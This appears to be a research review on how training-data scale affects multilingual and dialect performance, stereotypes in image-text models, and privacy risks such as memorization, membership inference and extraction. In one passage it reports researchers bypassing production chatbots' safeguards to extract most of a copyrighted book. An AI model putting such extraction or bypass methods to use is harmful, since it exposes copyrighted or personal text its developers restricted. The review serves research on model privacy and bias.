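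The gap between low-resource languages, which have little text online, and high-resource ones is narrowing. Across successive releases, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones. If 1 is a perfect score, the gap also narrowed in relative terms, because the low-resource shortfall fell from 3.7 to 3.3 times the high-resource one. However, the high-resource languages had less room to improve, and some languages are harder than others to translate to and from English.

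Models of the same generation can differ widely in low-resource languages. In chains of translations through such languages from Africa and South America, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model 43.7, according to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026). *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions. The middle half of the models fell within 8.5 points of each other in English, but were spread over 24.9 points in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. All these developers can draw on the same web, so the gaps between their models must depend heavily on how they use it.

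A strong score in English is a poor guide to how well a model does in other languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score, but its score also fell the most when the evidence was in another language.

A small gap can be misleading too. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' knowledge of a language in two ways, by examining the probabilities they assign and by asking them outright. For the lowest-resource languages, the two methods gave similar results at every size of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, because accuracy was already close to chance.

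In low-resource languages, models also make more errors in calculation, not only in reading the question. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested models at successive stages of solving mathematical word problems. For each standard deviation increase in a language's resources, the odds of using the right numbers from the problem were about 1.4 times as high, the odds of getting the intermediate calculations right were 1.6 times as high, and the odds of a correct final answer were 2.2 times as high. The disadvantage grows as the solution proceeds, so better reading alone would not remove it.

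Some of the inequality is in price, because companies charge by the token and a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may split an unfamiliar script into many small pieces. Burkert and colleagues found that the same work in Khmer can cost about six times as much with one company's tokenizer as with another's. Developers normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining, so adding training text afterwards doesn't change how it splits a language.

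### Dialects in current models

Accuracy gaps appear even between dialects of English, although models train on trillions of words of the language. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared models' performance on the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Every model family and size tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the problems in African American Vernacular English.

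Yang also examined nine open-weight models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. All nine predicted the African American English text less well. The probability they assigned to the correct next token was lower by a factor of about 1.75 on average, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. This may be partly because the text was inherently less predictable, but accuracy on the problems also fell by about 3 points. Splitting the text into single characters did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap, so the tokenizer does not fully explain it.

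Another of Yang's measurements bears on whether more standard English would help. For each text, Yang calculated how training on it would change a model's parameters, then compared the directions of these changes. The similarity was 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English, but only 0.35 for the same problem in the two dialects. This is weak evidence that the shared term in Rolf and colleagues' analysis is small and that speakers of the dialect need data of their own. But deleting 15 percent of the characters from standard text gave almost the same figure, 0.36, so the low similarity may be due to unfamiliar spelling. Yang trained no models, so could not test whether more dialect data would close the gap.

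The problem also occurs outside English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reports that rewriting standard Vietnamese in regional dialects lowered the average performance of ten models by 2.8 percent. The loss was 6.2 percent for one central dialect group, while scores for another group rose slightly.

*DiaLLM* (2026) tried a targeted remedy by further pretraining three open-weight models on 18 varieties of English from the International Corpus of English. It attributes the models' benchmark performance mainly to this pretraining and to supervised fine-tuning. Later post-training changed how the models wrote in ways the benchmarks did not capture. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that models that could detect the dialect's features in real conversations did not necessarily use them in their replies. It recommends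 changing how both pretraining and post-training data represent dialects.

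## Whether stereotypes fade as data grow

More text in a dialect may help a model understand the dialect's speakers without changing what it associates with them. Wang and colleagues' models still linked gender with occupation after training on 100 billion image-text pairs. Other researchers compared smaller public collections and reported that some stereotypes get worse as the data grow.

### Hateful captions in two LAION collections

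Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, which has about 2.3 billion English image-text pairs. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. A language model gave each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, targeting someone and being aggressive. Their hate content rate is the percentage of captions with at least one of these probabilities above a threshold, usually 0.5.

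The rate was 0.298 percent of captions in LAION-400M and 0.344 percent in LAION-2B. That is a rise of about 15 percent, but Birhane and colleagues report a more cautious figure of nearly 12 percent. They compared the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M (0.304) with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B (0.341). If these rates hold throughout both collections, LAION-400M has about 1.2 million such captions and LAION-2B has about 8 million.

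Size may not be the cause, because two random samples from one pool, filtered the same way, should have about the same rate whatever their sizes. LAION keeps an image and its caption only if their similarity score from OpenAI's CLIP is high enough, and it lowered the minimum from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues also suspect that the larger collection drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web.

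The scores are also rough. One caption, a joking plea for a man to burn his pants, scored 0.517 for aggression, above the threshold.

### The portrait test

The same researchers used studio portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database to test models trained on the two collections. These people had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. All wear the same gray T-shirt against a white background.

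For each portrait, a model chose the closest of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. The last seven came from OpenAI's bias test of CLIP. Changing the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B cut the share of portraits that the largest model labelled "human being" from 18.6 to 9.4 percent.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. Only three designs can be compared between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, because some of the models were snapshots of the same training run and others used a design trained on only one of the two collections. The table gives the percentage of portraits that each of the three designs labelled "criminal" when trained on each collection. The two smaller designs differ mainly in how finely they divide an image.

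| Design | Parameters | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89 → 49 | 63 → 27 | 44 → 33 | 13 → 21 |
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99 → 80 | 89 → 33 | 81 → 8 | 9 → 1 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 12 → 77 | 8 → 61 | 21 → 41 | 2 → 23 |

When trained on more data, the largest model applied the label "criminal" more often to every group, including the Latino and Asian groups not in the table. The smaller models applied it less often to almost every group. In ViT-B-32, the rate fell for both Black and White men, but the gap between them grew from 10 percentage points to 46.

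The paper also reports that the labels "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "orangutan" became rarer with the larger collection. This is a weak sign of progress, because they were already very rare for every model with the smaller one.

The largest model's shift toward "criminal" partly replaced another insulting label, "suspicious person". For Black men, "criminal" rose by about 63 points, "suspicious person" fell by about 65, and "human being" hardly changed. For White women, "human being" fell by 56 points, while both "criminal" and "suspicious person" rose.

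Birhane and colleagues mention that the batch size (the number of examples processed at each step) and the number of passes through the data varied as well as the data itself. The models trained on the larger collection also processed more than twice as many examples in total, counting repeats. The researchers acknowledge that replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse the results. The test is therefore good evidence that more data did not reliably remove these associations, but weak evidence that more data caused them.

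### Separating model size, data size and data source

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tried to separate the possible causes. They tested OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B, at the same two model sizes. The test photographs came from FairFace, which has cropped faces, and PATA, which has people in scenes such as offices.

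They measured bias as skew, which is how much more often a model applies a label to one group than to another. If a model labels 12 percent of Black men and 8 percent of White men as criminals, the skew is 0.5, because the first rate is 50 percent higher. A skew of 0 means equal rates. The table gives the skew in crime labels, with FairFace first and PATA second.

| Model | Training pairs | Gender skew | Racial skew |
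|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, small | 400 million | 1.19 / 1.09 | 1.81 / 3.59 |
| OpenAI CLIP, large | 400 million | 0.23 / 0.20 | 5.28 / 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million | 0.45 / 1.86 | 1.64 / 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion | 1.07 / 1.98 | 1.30 / 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million | 2.18 / 3.10 | 2.76 / 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion | 2.65 / 1.24 | 4.02 / 4.64 |

Al Sahili and colleagues' results for OpenCLIP are mixed, although they write that every measure of bias worsened with more data. They measured skew in crime labels and in adjectives about communion (warmth towards others) and agency (assertiveness and competence). Across these three topics, 14 of the 24 skews rose with more data and 10 fell. Racial skew in crime labels rose in three of four comparisons, including both for the large model.

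In the large models, gender skew depended more on the source of the data than on the amount. Of the models trained on 400 million pairs, the one trained on LAION had 9 to 16 times the gender skew of the one trained on OpenAI's private collection. Increasing the LAION data fivefold never changed the gender skew in crime labels by more than a factor of about 2.5. However, OpenAI's large model had the highest racial skew on FairFace.

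In both studies, the effect of more data depended on the model, and animal labels were rare. The studies differed in how often models labeled people as criminals. In the portrait test, that rate rose sharply for the largest model. In the later study, the large OpenCLIP model gave a crime label to 3 percent of FairFace images with either collection. Much of this difference is probably due to the studies' different photographs and lists of labels.

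They also measure inequality differently. In the largest model in the portrait test, the gap between Black and White men grew from 4 to 16 percentage points, but by the skew measure it shrank from about 0.5 to 0.3 because both rates rose so much.

### Comparisons across many models

Larger surveys of models are less affected by the quirks of a single training run. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They adapted a psychological test that measures whether people link pleasant things more readily with one group than with another.

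For a face or name w, let s(w) be its average similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. For groups X and Y, the bias is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both.

The choice of dataset predicted d, but neither the number of training pairs nor the number of parameters had a significant effect. Bias was highest in models trained on DFN, a collection that a neural network had filtered to improve accuracy. Their d was about 0.6 higher than in models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. Some datasets come in only one size, so the analysis had limited power to detect an effect of dataset size.

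Sarridis and colleagues tested for a different kind of failure by measuring accuracy on the group each model handled worst. On their hair-color test, models trained on the larger version of DFN had the highest average worst-group accuracy, at 86 percent. A filter can therefore help a model judge hair color without being misled by a person's sex and still leave it with strong associations between social groups and pleasantness.

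Sarridis and colleagues also give a reason to distrust comparisons of just two models. In 26 comparisons that changed only the model's size, worst-group accuracy on the car test rose 12 times and fell 13 times. In one model family, it fell from 82 percent to 34 percent in a larger model, then rose to 50 percent in a still larger one.

Dataset size may matter more for subtle stereotypes than for broad ones. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models reproduce the impressions people form from faces. Human-like judgments of traits that a photograph can't show, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. Models also reflected a bias more strongly when more people in a society shared it. These results need not contradict those of Ghate and colleagues,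 because a fairly small dataset may be enough to teach a broad association with pleasantness.

Training in more languages doesn't reliably reduce bias. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages and found that bias depended on the model's design, the resources available for a language and whether the language has grammatical gender.

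### From captions to stereotypes

If models learn stereotypes from the proportions in their data, someone with access to the data should be able to predict those stereotypes. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in the dataset. The gender classifier labelled about 42 percent as men and 35 percent as women, and could not determine a gender for the rest.

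They then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of these images was 57 percent higher than their share of the whole collection. The share was 51 percent higher for people perceived as Black, about three times as high for people perceived as Middle Eastern, and 22 percent lower for people perceived as White.

To test whether such patterns reach the models, the researchers used more than 2,000 social roles and descriptions, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each, they calculated the proportion of women among the single-gender images whose captions used the word. They compared this with how strongly CLIP linked the word to pictures of women. A linear fit explained between 57 and 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test photographs, and about 64 percent for Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related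 data.

This supports the argument that a larger sample of the same web reproduces the same skew. But the study is correlational, and its results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people perceived as non-White. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the unexplained bias is indirect. A word that rarely appears with pictures of women may still pick up a female association from words that often do.

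### Judgments of people by their dialect

Language models can show stereotypes that direct questions don't reveal. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models up to GPT-4. They gave each model a text in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. Many of the texts came in pairs that had the same meaning and differed mainly in dialect.

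The models linked African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", but gave much more positive adjectives when asked directly about African Americans. The researchers call the first kind of bias covert and the second overt. By their comparison, the covert stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in experiments with Americans since the 1930s.

The bias also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement from the defendant, they convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of Standard American English. Choosing between life in prison and death in a murder case, they sentenced 27.7 percent of speakers of African American English to death, compared with 22.8 percent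 of speakers of Standard American English.

Larger models understood African American English better and had less overt bias, but more covert bias. This is evidence against the hope that a model will stop stereotyping speakers once it understands them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because it was between models of different sizes, and the largest had also trained on more text.

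These models are now several generations old, but later work has found similar effects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found negative associations and biased decisions in every model tested. In this study, unlike the American one, naming the group produced more bias than using its dialect. Post-training may therefore have suppressed overt prejudice only towards the groups that developers had in mind. Hofmann worked on both studies, so the German one is not a fully independent replication.

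### What post-training changes

Human raters can penalize an openly racist answer. They are less likely to notice that a model recommends lower-status jobs to someone who writes in a dialect, because each recommendation looks reasonable by itself and the bias is visible only across many answers to matched requests. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had post-trained with human feedback, and found that overt bias fell while covert bias showed no clear change.

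Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-trained models were less likely than pretrained ones to represent race internally when a word such as "black" could mean either a race or a color. They propose that a model that doesn't register race may not apply the caution it learned in post-training. Strengthening the representation of race in early layers reduced the bias, which suggests that training a model to ignore race can be counterproductive.

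Reward models, which score outputs during post-training, can also carry biases from pretraining because developers usually build them from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten open-weight reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favored words about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about communion. The difference remained when the researchers used the same preference data and training method for both, and they traced it to the pretrained models.

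This finding concerns general values rather than stereotypes about particular groups, but it weakens the assumption that human feedback overwrites whatever a model learned in pretraining. A developer that discloses its preference data but not its reward model's pretraining data leaves out part of what influences the reward model's scores.

Developers' own bias tests mostly measure overt bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks which one was uncomfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that it can't be determined. Other versions supply the missing fact to test whether a model chooses the correct answer when it contradicts the stereotype.

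A high score shows that a model avoids guessing when a question openly names two groups. It is weak evidence of how the model responds to dialect, behaves in long conversations or makes hiring decisions when each applicant appears separately. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail the test Hofmann and colleagues devised. The questions reflect stereotypes common in the United States. They have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training.

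### Whether rebalancing works

If stereotypes come from the proportions in the data, developers can try to change the proportions. Equal numbers of men and women are not enough, because all the secretaries could still be women. Gender and occupation also need to be uncorrelated in the data.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues developed a method that selects and weights image-text pairs so that groups appear in the desired proportions and sensitive attributes no longer correlate with chosen labels. Fine-tuning CLIP models on the balanced data was effective against representation bias, the tendency to prefer one group's label when neither applies, but less effective against association bias. The indirect links that Girrbach and colleagues describe may be one reason, since removing the correlation between women and "secretary" leaves any correlation between women and "typing".

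Balancing tended to improve image classification but could hurt the matching of images to captions. With quality filtering and a newer model design, both improved slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77 to 77.5 percent, and the model's top five captions included a correct one 87 percent of the time, up from 86 percent. The main obstacle is therefore deciding in advance which groups and associations to balance, and then labelling them across a huge corpus. Girrbach and colleagues show that automatic labelling is possible at that scale, but people often disagree about the perceived race of a person in a photograph, and the classifiers cover only two genders.

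Some researchers adjust the trained model instead of the corpus. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* cites a Portuguese version of CLIP in which developers cut four types of bias by up to 98 percent without reducing accuracy. Al Sahili and colleagues had less success with three methods that change how a model processes text labels. One method removes the differences between phrases such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". On FairFace, it reduced the gender skew in crime labels from 2.65 to 0.79 for the large OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs. But it also raised racial skew from 4.02 to 6.84 and the share of all faces that received a crime label from 3 to 14 percent, which a test for gender bias alone would not have shown.

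## Whether a larger corpus protects personal data

Unlike a stereotype, which many pages repeat, a private person's address may appear on only one page. According to the dilution argument, a model becomes less likely to reveal that address as the rest of the corpus grows. Controlled experiments support this for the average record, but there are large exceptions. Researchers have recovered nearly all the text of some books from models trained on huge corpora.

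### Biographies planted in a training set

Dilution is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows how often a particular person's details appear in a web crawl. *Hubble* avoids this problem by using generated biographies of fictional people, each with a nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and identification number. It randomly assigns each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. It also inserts extracts from real court cases, chat logs, book passages and test questions, and removes web pages that already contained the same text. The insertions total about 80 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus.

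The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less of the inserted texts when it was trained on the larger corpus with the same number of copies. The model and the inserted texts did not change, so the extra training text is the likely cause. This is the most direct evidence for dilution, and the result holds for books and test questions as well as personal data.

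Larger models memorized more. The table shows how well a simple form of membership inference worked on the biographies. Membership inference is a way to infer from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data, and both attackers and auditors can use it. This version assumes that a model predicts a text better if it has trained on it. The score, called the AUC, is the probability that the test ranks a random biography from the training data above a random one that the team left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

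| Copies in the training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy was almost undetectable in either model, but 16 copies were nearly as detectable in the larger model as 64 were in the smaller one.

Detecting that a biography was in the training data is easier than getting the model to supply its contents. *Hubble* recovered details more accurately when more of the biography was already known. Given most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing detail with nearly 100 percent accuracy, even when the training data contained only 16 copies of it. Given only the person's name, the model was much less accurate. Accuracy also varied by type of detail. Email addresses were easy to recover, but the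 models did not produce identification numbers from a name alone, even though they did when given the rest of the biography. A failed attempt to recover a record is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored it.

The team also trained models with 1 billion parameters in which the texts were inserted during only part of the training. Models trained on the texts only in the first quarter retained none of them by the end, while models trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than those trained on them throughout. The team therefore recommends putting sensitive data early in training. That advice has limited use, because a developer who can identify sensitive data could usually remove it. Many developers also finish pretraining with a midtraining phase on specially selected documents, which leaves little further training in which any personal details in those documents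 could be forgotten.

These experiments used far less data than commercial developers do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger *Hubble* corpus. The number of biographies also stayed fixed as the corpus grew, whereas a larger web crawl would contain records about more people.

### How much a model can hold

A second line of evidence for dilution is that a model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that limit in *How much do language models memorize?* They first had to separate memorization from general knowledge, because a model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have memorized the answer or calculated it. They define unintended memorization as the information a model holds about a particular dataset beyond the general patterns of text.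 In practice, they measure how much further a passage can be compressed with the model's help than with a reference model that captures those general patterns.

To find the maximum, they trained small models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string 704 bits. As the number of strings grew, the total information stored in a model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

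At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. The next table divides this capacity evenly among all the tokens in a corpus and shows how many bits that leaves for a 200-token record. For comparison, a random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits.

| Training tokens | Capacity per 200-token record |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 58 bits |
| 500 billion | 12 bits |
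| 15 trillion | 0.4 bits |

An even share of the model's capacity would be enough to store a phone number with 100 billion training tokens, but not even one digit with 15 trillion. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters, and a model also needs capacity for grammar and general facts.

On real text, they found that models memorized less of each passage when the training set was larger. They also derived a scaling law for membership inference, in which success depends on the ratio of data to capacity. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19 million short passages, the law predicted a score of 0.95, and the observed score was 0.96. With 171 million passages, the predicted and observed scores were both 0.55, where 0.5 again means guessing. By this law, simple membership inference on an average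 passage should fail once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Their results on extraction, or getting a model to reproduce its training text, support dilution even more strongly. They removed all duplicates and gave models the openings of passages. Models trained on small datasets completed every passage they had trained on, while those trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. This suggests that the large-dataset models completed passages because the text was predictable, not because they had memorized it.

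However, the average is a poor guide to any one record. Spread evenly, 29 billion bits come to 0.4 bits per record, but the same bits could hold about 870 million phone numbers in full, and the capacity limit does not determine which records get the space.

When Morris and colleagues trained a model on more English text than it could hold, it memorized the passages with the rarest words most, even though each passage appeared only once. Of the twenty passages it memorized most, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew text that had slipped into the English data. The model could reproduce one whole Japanese passage from its first token. A slide from the *Hubble* team's 2026 conference talk reads "Models trained on large corpora don't memorize rare information", but this result is an exception, at least in a small model. A record that appears only once is easier to memorize if its wording is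 also rare.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on multilingual models that found that, among similar languages, those with less training text tended to show more memorization. Speakers of such a language may get worse answers from a model and also face a greater risk that it repeats what they wrote.

### What stronger membership tests find

Some texts are easier to predict than others, so simply comparing how well a model predicts different texts can miss weak signs that a text was in its training data. A stronger test accounts for this by training many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it. If the model under test predicts the text about as well as the reference models that trained on it, the text was probably in its training data.

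In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out whether earlier tests had failed only because they were weak. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and in the main experiment each made one pass over about 20 training tokens per parameter.

The stronger test did clearly better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion, with no steady trend across the sizes in between. The test detected signs of training data that weaker tests had missed, but those signs were weak for most records. It also requires training a hundred or more copies of the model, which an outsider is unlikely to do for a commercial model.

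Repetition raised the risk here as well. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data. When Hayes and colleagues instead made two passes through half the data, for the same total amount of training, the AUC rose to 0.744. They also found that texts seen later in training tended to be more at risk, which agrees with the timing results from *Hubble*.

Their models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than current models usually do. If the scaling law of Morris and colleagues holds, the average risk of membership inference in a current model should be lower still. But success at membership inference did not correlate with success at extraction, so a low average risk of the first can't rule out a high risk of the second. A developer should therefore report both.

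### Text recovered from large models

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from a language model, including rare and sensitive ones. Carlini's group later found that the amount of recoverable text rises with model size and with repetition in the training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow its usage rules. These studies show that large models memorize some text verbatim, but not how much of a particular work or record a model holds, since most of this research reported averages over many passages.

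In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on each of 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. That threshold is stricter than it seems, because a model that gave each correct token a probability of about 87 percent would only just reach it.

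Most of the models did not memorize most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy.

Commercial chatbots have extra protections, including training to refuse some requests and output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these prevent extraction. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter book that they recovered nearly word for word from each of four models in August and September 2025.

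| Model | Share recovered | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the percentages don't show which models are riskier. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less. Newer models have replaced all four, but the results show that post-training can leave memorized text in a model and restrict only whether the model outputs it. They also show that training on a corpus large enough for a leading commercial model did not prevent it from memorizing this book.

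Repetition is the most likely explanation for why models memorize famous books. Fans quote these books on many websites, and pirated copies circulate. The *Hubble* experiments help separate fame from repetition because the team inserted passages from popular and little-read old books equally often. The smaller models memorized both kinds about equally, and the larger ones memorized the popular books only slightly better. This suggests that fame matters mainly because it leads to more copies.

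A book is very different from a private person's address, so these studies don't show that a model will reveal an address that appeared once. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, argues that researchers have overstated the threat from verbatim memorization. It points out that developers usually make few passes over huge, varied corpora, and it describes the risk as especially small for text that appeared fewer than four times. The *Hubble* results for a single copy support this view. With four copies, however, membership inference on the larger model already scored 0.65. In the Olmo example, the best documents appeared seven times, so a page that appears once on the web can appear more than four times in training.

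### Records that come in many versions

Removing duplicates protects people only if software can recognize the duplicates. A newspaper, a court website and a forum may all report the same person's age, employer and street in different words. To imitate this, *Hubble* used another language model to reword each biography every time it appeared, and trained new models on the results.

In the easiest test, a model saw all of a biography except one detail, which it had to choose from a list. The model with 8 billion parameters was 100 percent accurate after training on exact copies and 89 percent accurate after training on reworded ones. But when it saw only the person's name, it was more accurate after training on reworded biographies, provided the number of copies was high. Varied wording seems to teach a model the facts about a person, while exact repetition seems to teach it a string that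 it can continue only from a familiar opening. This would make a model trained on varied wording more likely to reveal personal details to a stranger who types in only a name.

This is a serious problem for people whose details others have spread deliberately. If harassers post a woman's address on dozens of forums, each time with a different insult, a filter for near-copies may keep many of the posts, and a larger crawl will probably find more of them. Dilution then protects her less than it protects someone whose address appears only once, even though she is among the people who most need protection.

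Developers also lack a reliable way to remove a person's data from a trained model when that person asks them to. The team tested three methods for making a model forget half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times. All three also damaged what the model knew about the other half and its performance on unrelated texts.

### Lower risk per record, but more records

A larger crawl contains more people's records as well as more text to dilute them. In 2025, Hong and colleagues reported finding personal documents in CommonPool, a public collection of images and captions from the web. Dilution doesn't prevent this kind of exposure, because anyone who downloads the collection can view the documents without using a model.

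The expected number of personal records a model leaks is the number in its training corpus multiplied by the risk to each one. Suppose a corpus contains 1 million personal records and the risk is 4 in 1,000, so the expected number of leaks is 4,000. If a larger corpus contains 5 million records and the risk falls to 1 in 1,000, each record is a quarter as likely to leak, but the expected number of leaks rises to 5,000.

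These numbers are invented, but in general the total falls only if the risk per record falls by a larger factor than the number of records grows. A company that reports only the leakage rate could truthfully claim an improvement even if more people had their data exposed.

Whether totals rise in practice is unclear. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 memorized a smaller share of its training passages than Olmo 2 did at the same model size, which it attributes to Olmo 3's larger corpus, but that the total number of memorized passages increased. However, the study sampled 300,000 passages from each source of training text, with 48 sources for Olmo 3 and only about a dozen for Olmo 2, so the higher total may reflect a larger sample. The passages were also mostly code, mathematics and general text, which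 may be memorized differently from personal records.

The capacity limit gives some reason to expect totals to stop rising if the model stays the same size. Morris and colleagues found that once a model was full, more data left total memorization about the same but spread it over more passages. Memorizing less of each passage should reduce leaks, because a few bits of a phone number are useless to a stranger. But developers tend to enlarge the model along with the corpus, and doubling the parameters doubles the capacity.

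Averages also depend on what the developer does after pretraining. If a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer emails, those emails make up a large share of the later training, however large the original corpus was. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the frequency of personal data was a poor predictor of memorization at this stage. In one set of documents, details in the headers were among the most frequent items, but models memorized them only at a much higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the parameters more. Counting copies can therefore mislead a company about the risk from fine-tuning, although it is a useful guide to the risk from pretraining.

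### A guarantee for every record

A larger corpus dilutes each record, which lowers the average privacy risk but doesn't guarantee any particular person's privacy. In ordinary training, a passage full of rare words can change the parameters much more than a typical passage does. Differentially private training limits the influence of every record, including one with unusual wording, by capping its effect at each step and adding random noise that helps hide the remaining influence.

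The resulting guarantee covers every possible membership test, including those not yet invented. VaultGemma limits ε, the measure of how much one record may change the result, to 2. At that limit, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of the passages that were not in the training data can correctly flag at most about 7.4 percent (e² times 1 percent) of those that were. This figure ignores δ, the tiny extra allowance in the definition.

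The same reasoning limits the AUC to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.88 when ε is 2. Hayes and colleagues never reached even 0.7 on ordinary models trained in one pass, so for an average record the formal guarantee is weaker than the protection dilution already seems to provide. But the guarantee also covers unusual records, such as the Japanese passage that the small model could reproduce.

Limiting what a model learns from any single passage substantially reduces its factual knowledge, as VaultGemma's poor trivia score showed. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid because the training procedure can't distinguish a useful fact that appears on one page from a private address that does.

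More data can reduce the accuracy lost to this noise. If each step combines 100 times as many passages and the amount of noise stays the same, the noise has a hundredth of its former effect on the average change. A developer with a corpus 100 times larger can do this without using any passage more often. A larger corpus therefore dilutes ordinary records and also lets a developer guarantee privacy with less loss of accuracy. The second benefit requires the developer to adopt differential privacy and use more computation for the larger steps.

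VaultGemma's guarantee covers passages, not people, so it is weaker for a person whose details appear in many passages. Repetition is therefore a problem for differential privacy as well as for dilution, unless the developer can group all the text about each person. On the open web, that would require identifying the people in billions of documents, which itself threatens privacy.

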